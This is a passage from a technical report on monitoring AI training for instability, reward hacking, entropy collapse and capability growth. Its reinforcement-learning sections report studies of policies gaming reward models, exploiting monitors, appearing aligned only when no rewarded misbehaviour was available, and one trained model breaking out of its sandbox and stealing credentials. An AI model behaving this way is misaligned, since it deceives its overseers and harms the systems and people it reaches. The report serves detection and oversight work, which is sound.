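| Noisy-data experiments | about 1,800 | some runs above it diverge |
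| High-learning-rate experiments | about 4,000 | some runs above it diverge |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model | about 4,800 | normal |

*MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found that 26 to 28 of the Qwen model's heads had logits above 100 by design. Instead of using 100 as the threshold, it set each head's threshold at 1.1 times the largest logit in the first ten steps of further training. Clipping doesn't prevent every failure. In *Musec* (2026), Muon with QK-Clip still diverged at a very high learning rate, while a method that limits the optimiser's momentum converged.

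### How much warning a growing logit gives

Suppose the largest attention logit is 20 and grows by 0.5 per cent per step, and that earlier runs of the same model failed at about 100. The time left is

ln(100/20) / ln(1.005) ≈ 323 steps

At ten seconds per step, 323 steps take 54 minutes. An alarm set to go off when the logit passes 30 does so after 82 steps, which leaves 241 steps, or 40 minutes. If the software reads the logit only every 200 steps, the first reading above 30 is 54, and only 123 steps, or about 20 minutes, remain.

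A loss alarm cannot go off until the loss has risen, which in this example happens at step 323 or later. The K2-Horizon monitor's rollback test requires ten high values in a row and runs every half hour, so it could take another 190 steps to respond. The lead time depends on how the logit grows. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes logit growth as often nearly linear. At a constant 0.1 per step, the same logit would take 800 steps to reach 100.

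### Gradient norms and adaptive clipping

The gradient norm is easy to monitor because the software already calculates it for clipping, but it gives little warning. *K2-Horizon* reports that in the first phase of the flagship's training, each one-standard-deviation rise in the logarithm of the norm over the last ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9. Spikes in the final run began about once every 2,500 steps, so a rise of three standard deviations would increase the chance to about 1 in 370 per step. An engineer who stopped the run at every such rise would nearly always do so unnecessarily.

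Many false alarms can be acceptable if the automatic response barely disrupts training. For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues clipped gradients with a norm above 1.0 and skipped five updates whenever the norm exceeded 5. Once training had settled, clipping affected 0.16 per cent of steps, always one step at a time. The skip rule was triggered only twice, at norms of 5.78 and 6.88, which is too few times to measure a benefit.

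A fixed limit becomes too loose as gradients shrink. If the typical norm has fallen to 0.2, a limit of 1.0 lets through a norm of 0.9. ZClip, the method of Kumar and colleagues, therefore keeps running estimates of the norm's mean μ and standard deviation σ. It acts when the latest norm is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the norm is z standard deviations above it, the software scales the gradient down to

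μ + (2.5² / z) × σ

If gradient norms have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a norm of 0.9 has a z-score of 14, and ZClip reduces it to 0.22. It reduces more extreme norms to values even closer to the mean. ZClip then uses the clipped value to update its estimates of the mean and standard deviation, so that one spike doesn't inflate the next limit.

Kumar and colleagues compared four methods on a model with a billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens with a learning rate of 0.001.

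| Method | Loss spikes | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 12 | 2.90 |
| Fixed limit of 1.0 | 6 | 2.33 |
| AutoClip (a percentile of all earlier norms) | 0 | 2.20 |
| ZClip | 0 | 2.18 |

Most of the gain comes from letting the limit adapt, since AutoClip did almost as well. At a learning rate of 0.003, training failed with the fixed limit, ending at a loss of 5.14, while ZClip reached 2.14. At 0.005, both failed. At 0.0005, the best learning rate for the fixed limit, their final losses differed by only 0.03. ZClip is therefore most useful for runs with high learning rates. Kumar and colleagues had not yet tested it on larger models.

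### Why automatic clipping can hide the growth

A log of the gradient norm after clipping does not show growth above the clipping limit. With a fixed limit of 1.0, a norm that grows from 2 to 2,000 appears as a flat line at 1.0. The monitor needs the norm before clipping, which the K2 Team logs, and the share of recent steps in which gradients were clipped.

Like other rolling baselines, ZClip can also miss steady growth, because its baseline rises with the gradient norm. With its default settings, which keep 97 per cent of the old estimates at each step, the norm could grow smoothly by almost 7 per cent per step, or more than 800-fold in 100 steps, without triggering the rule.

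Clipping may also fail to slow the growth it hides. If clipping scales down every gradient by the same factor, Adam's gradient average and the square root of its variance estimate shrink together, so the steps stay the same size. This may explain why every run that collapsed in Xie and colleagues' experiments did so with gradient clipping active. ZClip was also clipping continuously in the failed run with a learning rate of 0.005.

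QK-Clip holds the largest logit near 100, so an alarm at 150 would probably never go off, but the correction factors still show the growth. If a head's logits would grow by 0.5 per cent per step and the software corrects them every ten steps, each correction multiplies them by about 0.95. After 1,000 steps, the hundred factors multiply to 1/147, so without clipping the logits would have grown about 147-fold at that rate. The engineer can use the running total of −ln(τ/S) for each head as the metric, where τ/S is the correction factor. Normalisation leaves no such factors to log, and after QK-Guard acts, the query weights can keep growing while the logits stay low, so the engineer needs to monitor the weights separately.

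### A predictor that combines several signals

Combining metrics could in principle give an earlier alarm than any one of them. Fatima (2025), in *A Proactive Reliability Metric for Detecting Failures in Large Language Model Training*, a paper from the industry track of the EMNLP conference, proposes a score called the R-Metric:

R = 0.10 × hardware errors + 0.45 × gradient variance + 0.70 × loss drift

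Gradient variance is the spread of gradient norms across the processors that share the work, and loss drift is how far the validation loss is from its recent average. The software ranks each signal against its last 100 values, smooths the rank and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm when R exceeds 0.57.

Fatima simulated 720 runs, 40 for each combination of three model types and six faults. She reports that 95 per cent of alarms were correct, that the score caught 99 per cent of failures, and that the average lead time was 380 steps. In tests on real hardware with four models of up to a billion parameters, the score caught every injected fault 250 to 260 steps before failure. In the 299 healthy steps before the fault, the four models had 0, 1, 3 and 12 false alarms, an average of one every 75 steps.

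The published details undermine these results. If all three signals are at their median, each converts to 0.5, and R is 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, which is above the alarm threshold. A comparison with other detectors gives different figures for the simulations, with 81 per cent of alarms correct and 80 per cent of failures caught. It also lists a first alarm at step 60 and a failure at step 400, although the protocol injects faults only from step 300 onwards. If that run followed the protocol, the alarm came before any fault was injected. A table on the choice of weights shows that the score detected no faults.

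The simulated faults are also a poor substitute for real ones. For a gradient explosion, the published code multiplies the recorded loss by 500 and gradient norms by 100 to 1,000. A loss of 2.5 would immediately become 1,250. Fatima counts any loss above 100 as a failure, so an alarm triggered by the fault could give no lead time. Real instability can build up through feedback between weights and gradients, but these edits to the log skip that process. Fatima names the reliance on simulated faults as the main limitation.

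Detecting broken machines is a separate and easier task. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues) describes a system that ByteDance ran for over a year on training jobs with up to thousands of machines. It reacts in 3.6 seconds on average, and about 90 per cent of its detections are correct. The system compares machines that are doing similar work at the same moment, so the healthy ones provide the baseline. Attention logits can grow even when every machine is working perfectly, because the problem is in the model itself.

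## Monitoring reward and task success in reinforcement learning

Reward is supposed to rise in reinforcement learning, so an alarm on steep growth would go off in the best runs as well as the worst. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run whose reward rose for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell, which anyone watching only the reward would have mistaken for a success.

### Four reasons for a steep rise

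Reward can rise steeply because the policy is learning, the tasks have become easier, the scorer has developed a fault, or the policy is reward hacking. The table shows what other metrics usually do in each case. Held-out success is the success rate on tasks kept out of training, judged by a scorer the engineers trust. Reward variance is the spread of rewards among several attempts at the same task.

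| Cause | Held-out success | KL divergence from the reference model | Token entropy | Response length | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | rises | rises gradually | usually falls | rises or falls gradually | peaks when half the attempts succeed, then falls |
| Easier tasks | no change | little immediate change | often drops at once | often drops at once | drops if most attempts now succeed |
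| Faulty scorer | no change at first | no change at first | no change at first | no change at first | jumps at once; zero if everything passes |
| Reward hacking | flat or falling | rises, sometimes only slightly | often falls as one trick takes over | moves towards whatever the trick needs | rises while some attempts use the trick, then falls |

When reward rises, easier tasks and a new scorer fault are the simplest causes to rule out, because they raise the reward even of a policy that hasn't changed. An engineer can run an old checkpoint on this week's tasks, which are easier if the checkpoint does better than it used to. The engineer can also rescore last week's stored answers with this week's scorer, which has changed if the scores are higher. These checks can't reveal a scorer flaw that was there from the start. If the policy happens to produce wrong answers that pass because of such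 a flaw, it will soon learn to produce more of them.

Learning and reward hacking are hard to tell apart because both move the policy away from the reference model and tend to lower its entropy. Only success on held-out tasks reliably distinguishes them.

### How optimisation backfires

A reward model is a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is trained hard to maximize such a model's score. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained the policy on a small model's score (the proxy) and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

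True reward first rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the policy at the start, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The slope of this curve is a − b − b log d. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so true reward peaks at

d = e^(a/b − 1)

R returns to zero when log d = a/b, where d is always e (about 2.72) times its value at the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, R peaks at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, and returns to zero at d = e^2.5, or about 12.2.

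Gao and colleagues could not find a good formula for the proxy score, but it eventually seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d. The table is based on the assumption that the score equals d. The last column gives the slope of the true reward relative to that of the proxy.

| d | KL divergence | Proxy reward | True reward | Gap | True gain per unit of new proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
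| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 1.68 | 1.3 | 0.16 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 36 | 6.0 | 1.70 | 4.3 | −0.12 |
| 8 | 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 | 6.7 | −0.23 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 12.2 | 0 | 12.2 | −0.40 |

The proxy reward shows no unusual change when true reward peaks. In runs without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly linearly. If true reward peaked at step 450, it would return to its starting value at about step 1,220, while the proxy climbed in a nearly straight line throughout. A detector for accelerating growth would therefore not trigger, and any detector that monitors only the proxy would miss the decline in true reward, however well it was tuned.

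### Watching the gap

A better detector samples the policy's answers at regular intervals, scores each with both the proxy and a trusted scorer, and tracks the average difference between the two scores, which must be on a common scale. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and calibrated the proxies against held-out preferences.

Some gap between the proxy's gain and the true gain is normal, even while both scores are rising, because a policy trained on a noisy proxy will partly select answers that the proxy happens to overrate. A more useful alarm tracks the trusted score's recent gain as a fraction of the proxy's. In the example, an alarm with a threshold of one third would go off at a d of about 2, less than halfway to the peak. The policy is still improving at that point, so the engineer has time to look at answers before deciding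 whether to stop.

Trusted scores cost money, and the number needed depends on what they are used to detect. Suppose individual true scores have a standard deviation of 1, as do the differences between proxy and true scores. Between a d of 4.5 and a d of 6, true reward falls by only 0.09, and detecting that fall at three standard errors takes about 2,100 trusted scores at each point. The gap between proxy and true reward grows by 1.6 over the same range, and detecting that growth takes only seven scores at each point. A small sample can therefore show that true reward has stopped keeping up with the proxy long before anyone can confirm that it is falling.

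On pass/fail tasks, the gap is the share of answers that pass the training scorer but fail the trusted one, assuming the reverse is rare. Suppose this share is normally 2 per cent and the software checks 400 answers every 20 steps, so each check has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If the share rises to 3.4 per cent, a shift of two standard errors, CUSUM with a threshold of 5 detects it after about four checks, or 80 steps. At 512 answers per step, the checks cover 4 per cent of the policy's output. That is practical if the trusted scorer is a program with hidden tests, but a person who takes three minutes per answer would need 20 hours for each check. Checking only high-reward answers would make better use of that person's time, because successful hacks receive high reward.

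### Dating the onset of hacking

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models with a known flaw in the reward. One language model judged the answers, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The average gap between the rewards with and without the bonus was therefore half the share of answers with that feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of task and feature. On a test of instruction following, the model that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus.

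They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which both the smoothed gap and the feature's share among high-scoring answers passed set thresholds. To limit the influence of any one choice, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. Onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. Hacking began earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training then reinforced both together. In one run, the 12 results ranged from step 301 to step 443, so no single step clearly marked the onset.

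Wang and colleagues then tested whether several detectors could find the onset from the answers and proxy scores alone. Their own detector, a language-model agent that can search the logs and run calculations, found all six onsets, with errors totaling 120 steps. General coding agents also found all six, with total errors of 198 to 420 steps. Monitors that read the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed three. These tests all took place after training. Wang and colleagues' agent compares early checkpoints with late ones and narrows the interval between them, so its estimate of step 86 for an onset at step 91 doesn't mean it could have raised an alarm five steps early.

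In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to forecast the onset of reward hacking before a run begins. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the answers are hacks, and they collected 325 runs on programming problems with two known loopholes. A policy that hacked more often at the start did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Repeated runs of the same recipe also differed, so the forecast is a range of steps. Onset came earlier when the policy made more attempts per problem or when easy problems came first.

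The simulator used ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict when the hack would begin under eight unseen recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its error in the median onset was 11.3 per cent. Estimates from five real runs of each target recipe had an error of 23.5 per cent, because five runs are too few to average out the randomness. A forecast like this can't replace a live monitor, but it could show engineers when to check more often. It requires reference runs with the same pool of problems and a detector that already works for the hack.

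How quickly hacking appears also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. If a detector is tested only on runs with planted, easily found loopholes, the rise it needs to detect in practice may be much slower.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, is the work closest to frontier training. The researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. The model learned to hack, and in simulated security tests it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. The checkpoint from before this training never made unauthorised attacks. This comparison makes hacking a plausible cause of the attacks, but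 it can't show when the behaviour began or how much warning a live monitor would have given.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes a detector built to run during training. It summarises each window of recent rewards by ten features, including their trend and the number of sudden jumps, and flags the window if its anomaly score is above the 90th percentile of scores in the detector's training data. If healthy runs looked like those data, the detector would flag about one healthy window in ten. That false-alarm rate may be acceptable for selecting transcripts to review, but too high for deciding when to stop a run.

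### Why to plot success as log-odds

An alarm set to go off when half of all answers are hacks will sound long after the growth began. Suppose the share of hacks starts at 0.1 per cent and each step multiplies the odds of hacking by 1.05. The log-odds of a share p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so they rise by ln 1.05 at each step.

| Step | Share of answers that are hacks | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | −6.9 |
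| 47 | 1% | −4.6 |
| 97 | 10% | −2.2 |
| 142 | 50% | 0 |
| 187 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 236 | 99% | 4.6 |

Hacking rises at a constant rate in log-odds throughout training, but as a percentage it seems to be absent for most of the first hundred steps and then to take off. An engineer who noticed the slope when the share was 1 per cent would catch the problem 95 steps earlier than one who waited for 50 per cent. The SimHack simulator also updates on this kind of logarithmic scale and converts the results back into probabilities.

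The same applies to genuine task success. A pass rate that goes from 50 to 73, 88 and 95 per cent looks as though it is slowing down, but its log-odds rise steadily from 0 to 1, 2 and 3. Steady progress in log-odds forms an S-curve when plotted as a percentage, so a detector that uses percentages will report an acceleration at the start and a slowdown at the end even if the pace was constant. On the log-odds scale, a bend in the curve means that the pace has changed.

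However, log-odds are noisier when the share of hacks is close to 0 or 100 per cent. With 400 answers, their standard error is about 0.1 at a share of 50 per cent and 0.5 at 1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, two checks in three would find no hacks, which gives log-odds of minus infinity. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of both hacks and non-hacks, and the detector should also give less weight to the noisier values. The software has to check about 3,000 answers for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one hack at a share of 0.1 per cent.

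### What KL and entropy alarms can add

Most trainers already calculate the KL divergence, so an alarm on it costs almost nothing. The difficulty is where to put the limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the amount of preference data behind the reward model. In their theoretical model, the true gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

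Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the reference model can't raise this bound. With 30,000 comparisons and a p of 1 per cent, the logarithm is 6.4. Ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 8.7.

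Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons supported the predicted form, with fits that explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. The formula is more useful for adjusting an existing limit after the data change than for setting a first one, because p is hard to measure and methods differ in how much KL divergence they use. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than choosing the best of several answers, for the same gain. They also found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping, ending the rise sooner without improving the true reward at a given divergence.

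A harmful change may also barely affect the average KL divergence per token. If a trick depends on one token whose probability rises from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, it adds about ln 100, or 4.6, to the KL divergence of the whole answer. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0046 per token, which the metric's normal fluctuation could easily hide.

A policy's entropy falls in healthy runs as well as failing ones. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites an empirical formula in which performance equals B − A × e^H, where H is the policy's entropy and A and B are constants. If the formula holds, performance can't exceed B − A, the value at zero entropy, and a policy whose entropy has fallen from 0.4 to 0.05 has already made about 90 per cent of the improvement available. Low entropy would then mostly mean that further training won't help much.

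*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) disputes that entropy and performance are so tightly linked. It found that performance could keep improving without a loss of entropy and that the correlation depended heavily on the task. Severe entropy collapse did coincide with poor calibration, meaning that the model's confidence no longer matched its accuracy. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) notes that a run can seem to postpone entropy collapse simply because it learns more slowly, and therefore compares runs at the same training score instead of the same step.

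### Collapse in group-relative training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular method in which the policy attempts each task several times. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of that attempt. If all attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

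*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected reward variance within a group of g pass-or-fail attempts as p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g, where p is the success rate. With eight attempts, the expected variance is 0.22 at a success rate of 50 per cent and 0.017 at 2 per cent. The chance that all eight attempts have the same result is under 1 per cent at a success rate of 50 per cent and 85 per cent at 2 per cent. It is also 85 per cent at a success rate of 98 per cent, so low reward variance can mean that the policy has mastered the tasks or that it can't do them at all. A variance alarm should therefore show the success rate as well.

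Groups of attempts that all receive the same reward are common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 59 per cent of 16,882 steps in a run on mathematics problems with eight attempts each. The figure rose from 54 per cent early in the run to 62 per cent late. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) found a similar pattern in three models, where the variance and the share of these groups were stable early on and drifted later. A baseline taken from the first steps would therefore produce more and more alarms.

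Dividing by the standard deviation can also create a feedback loop. Suppose four attempts all fail but earn small bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for something unrelated to success. Their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, and would be the same if the bonuses were a tenth as large. When every attempt fails, making the bonus smaller therefore doesn't weaken the training signal to pursue it.

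*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studied this in 74 training runs, mainly on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The bonus rewarded the policy for predicting what it would observe next. All eleven runs that kept both this bonus and the usual division, with no other safeguards, collapsed. The policies moved to places where nothing surprising happened, so their predictions became perfect and their success rate fell to about zero. Fewer successes meant more groups in which every attempt failed, and the bonus dominated those groups, which reduced success further. In the two runs where Wang logged the share of all-failed groups live, it rose to 100 per cent, whereas in healthy runs it fell to about 25 per cent.

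Someone watching a dashboard could easily have missed the collapse. In one comparison, the collapsed policy took invalid actions 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a healthy one. Entropy recovered after the collapse even though the policy did not, so a low-entropy alarm would have turned off.

Wang's evaluation of a warning rule comes closest to testing an online detector. The rule gives a warning when entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 95 per cent, and episodes last at least 95 per cent of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, then applied the rule unchanged to 14 others. It flagged all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in the 11 healthy runs. The rule uses only past values, so it could have run live, but Wang tested it on stored logs.

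Entropy alone did much worse. In one run it fell to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28 to 59 per cent, so stopping there would have lost one of the better runs. Requiring all three signs avoids this mistake but limits the rule to one kind of failure. The length condition was never met in some larger models that collapsed for a different reason.

Three successes out of three are also weak evidence, because a rule that catches only 37 per cent of collapses would do that well one time in twenty. The warnings may also give less time than they appear to, because Wang counts back from the point where success has almost vanished, and nothing tried after the earlier turning point rescued a policy. Switching off the division 70 steps after the first evaluation without a success brought no recovery in 50 further steps. When Wang left out the division from the start, the policy kept its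 bonus and reached 51.6 per cent success, against 49.5 per cent for the run with no bonus. A warning 13 steps ahead probably came too late to do more than save computing time.

Small validation sets also make the turn hard to detect. Wang's runs used 32 episodes per check, which gives the success rate a standard error of up to 8.8 percentage points. Reducing that maximum to 2 points would take about 625 episodes.

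### When the policy can fool the trusted scorer

All of this assumes that the trusted score stays reliable, but a policy that learned to exploit one scorer may learn to exploit another. The risk is greatest when engineers put the trusted score into the reward. *Steering RL Training*, which compares countermeasures, reports some cases in which the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. Deng and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to predict hacking in advance instead of penalising it.

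Engineers can keep the trusted score out of the reward, so that no gradient pushes the policy towards fooling it. Some pressure remains if they use the score to choose which runs to keep. To estimate that pressure, we can use Gao and colleagues' formula for the KL divergence from picking the best of n answers, ln n − (n − 1)/n. For the best of ten runs, it gives 1.4, compared with 20 at the peak in the earlier example. The first number measures a shift in which run is kept and the second a shift in what one policy writes, but the comparison suggests that occasional selection exerts much less pressure than training. Engineers could check whether even this was too much by keeping a second trusted score that nobody looks at until the end.

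Keeping the scores separate doesn't help if both miss the same errors. Hidden tests written from the same mistaken specification as the visible ones will pass the same wrong programs, and the gap will stay at zero. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the clean judge and the biased judge were the same language model with different instructions, so the gap could reveal the planted flaw but not any weakness of the model itself. A trusted scorer should therefore work differently from the proxy, for example by running a program that the proxy only reads.

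Held-out tasks need to contain the same kind of opportunities to hack for reward as the training tasks, or a policy that hacks whenever it can will pass them without hacking. Qi and colleagues found that their model appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or offered no rewarded way to misbehave. People can also read a sample of the highest-scoring answers. A reader who checks 100 of them has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a trick that appears in 3 per cent, although recognising the trick may be harder than encountering it.

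## Monitoring capability across models and research teams

A training run logs thousands of values a day, but only a handful of AI models a year set a new capability record. With so few data points, how analysts build and correct a score can matter more than which alarm rule they choose. For one model in 2026, how analysts treated cheating was alone enough to change the result by more than a year's worth of progress.

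### METR's time horizon

METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. Let p be the chance that the agent succeeds, t the time the task takes a person, and h the time horizon. The curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

When t equals h, the right-hand side is 0, so p is 50 per cent. If h is 10 hours and b is 0.6, the agent succeeds on 65 per cent of five-hour tasks and 80 per cent of two-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for both 50 and 80 per cent success, based on over a hundred tasks. Tadepalli notes that the two horizons have had the same doubling time, so either can be used to monitor growth.

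On a logarithmic scale, a horizon in runaway growth would rise further and further above the baseline's straight line. If the growth were super-exponential, the curve would also bend upwards.

Models set new records every few months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3 hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee concludes that this apparently sharp acceleration might have been a statistical artefact. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR had too few failures to establish an upper limit.

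### How the start date changes the trend

METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times for the same indicator, depending on where the data start.

| Data from | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Tadepalli gives a 95 per cent interval of 162 to 223 days for the trend since 2019 and 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023. The intervals narrowly avoid overlapping, which suggests that growth sped up. They are not independent, though, because the data since 2019 include the data since 2023.

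The drop from 131 to 89 days is harder to judge. An analyst who tries several start dates and reports the fastest trend has in effect searched for a change point, and needs a higher alarm threshold than one who fixed the date in advance. A later start also leaves fewer models to fit the trend to. Developers are withdrawing old models too, which is partly why METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models when it revised its tasks in January.

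Later corrections can also change the trend. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered recent time-horizon estimates by up to 20 per cent. If such a correction grew steadily from zero to 20 per cent over a year, an 89-day doubling time would become 97 days. Cheating had a much larger effect on METR's June estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranged from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

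The next table converts these uncertainties into doublings, and then into the time those doublings would take at one every 131 days.

| Source of uncertainty | Size in doublings | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| March correction, up to 20 per cent | 0.3 | 6 weeks |
| Interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 | 16 months |
| Scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 to over 270 hours | 4.6 or more | 20 months or more |

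Anyone monitoring capability therefore has to decide how to count cheating before the scores arrive, and apply the same rule to every model. If METR had counted cheating as success for one model and as failure for the next, the time horizon could have appeared to collapse even while the models were improving.

By the spring, the best models' time horizons had passed 16 hours, the ceiling above which METR considered its measurements unreliable. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as much longer and more open-ended, with estimated human completion times. Those estimates raise the ceiling but introduce another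 error. If people would need 20 hours for tasks that METR rates at 40, every horizon near that length is one doubling too high.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the two faster trends in the January table and equals tenfold growth a year, the pace estimated earlier in 2026 in the online post *METR Time Horizons*. The post also included a forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows neither a slowdown nor further acceleration so far.

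### How many models it takes to tell two trends apart

Suppose models scatter around their trend by half a doubling, so a typical model is 40 per cent above the line or 30 per cent below it. An analyst wants to know whether the horizon is now doubling every 89 days or every 131 days. These rates are 4.1 and 2.8 doublings a year, a difference of 1.3.

The standard error of a fitted slope is

s / √(sum of (tᵢ − t̄)²)

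Here, s is the scatter, tᵢ is the release date of model i, and t̄ is the average release date. With six models evenly spaced over six months, the standard error is 1.2 doublings a year, so the two trends are about 1.1 standard errors apart, which is far too close to support an alarm. With ten models over a year, the standard error falls to 0.5 and the trends are about 2.7 standard errors apart.

Most of the improvement comes from the longer period. Ten models released within six months would separate the trends by only 1.3 standard errors. More frequent releases help a monitor less than one might expect, especially if the models are closely related and share errors.

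A trusted baseline would help more. If the analyst knew the level and slope of the 131-day trend exactly up to the change point, six models over the next six months would separate the new trend from the old by about 2.0 standard errors, and ten over a year by about 4.9. The old trend is uncertain, so the true figures lie somewhere in between. The assumed scatter may also be too small, since the interval for Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of nearly one doubling for that model alone. Twice the scatter would halve all these separations.

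### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To put scores from many tests on one scale, Epoch AI gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses them so that the following curve fits the published scores as closely as possible:

log-odds of the score = a × (C − D)

On a test with a slope of 0.1, each gain of ten index points therefore adds 1 to the log-odds. The index can keep rising after models have mastered a test, as long as they also take harder ones. A model's score can also change slightly when Epoch AI adds results for other models, because every new result affects the estimated difficulty of the tests. A monitor should therefore save each edition of the index so that analysts can later see the scores that were available at the time, not just the revised ones.

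Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the record scores and placed the break where the fit was best, in April 2024. Scores then grew by about 15 points a year, so an acceleration of 90 per cent implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

We can estimate when an alarm could first have gone off. After the break, the gap between the best score and the old trend line grew by about 7 points a year. The 90 per cent interval for o1-mini is five points wide, so the standard error of one score is about 1.5 points. The table assumes that the analyst knew the old line exactly and that each record model was on the new one.

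| Record model | Time since the break | Excess over the old line | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 5 months | 3.0 points | 1.9 |
| o1, December 2024 | 8 months | 4.7 points | 3.1 |
| o3, April 2025 | 12 months | 7.1 points | 4.7 |

A limit of three standard errors would have raised the alarm in December 2024, eight months after the break, if the old trend line had been known exactly, but it was not. If its slope was estimated from two years of data and uncertain by one point a year, the alarm would have come around mid-2025. Even that date is hypothetical, because Epoch AI's paper on the method only appeared in 2025.

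The index shows no clear second break. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 (September 2026), a gain of 17 points. At 14 points a year, the gain would have been 15 points. The 2-point excess is slightly smaller than the standard error of the difference between two such scores.

### Indicators of research done by AI

Test scores show a feedback loop only after it has produced a better model, but records of how developers work could show it earlier. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen indicators. Six mainly concern whether people can still supervise the research, such as how often AI systems try to subvert it and how many defects get through review. The other eight relate more directly to runaway growth.

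| Indicator | What runaway growth might look like | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | each new model gains more log-odds than the last | test answers leaking into training data |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and both together | AI alone overtakes mixed teams on longer and longer tasks | easier tasks or less skilled participants |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | the yearly percentage fall keeps growing | a single large saving |
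| Staff reports of productivity | the reported multiple keeps rising | enthusiasm for a new tool |
| How researchers spend their time | hands-on work shrinks while output speeds up | a reorganisation |
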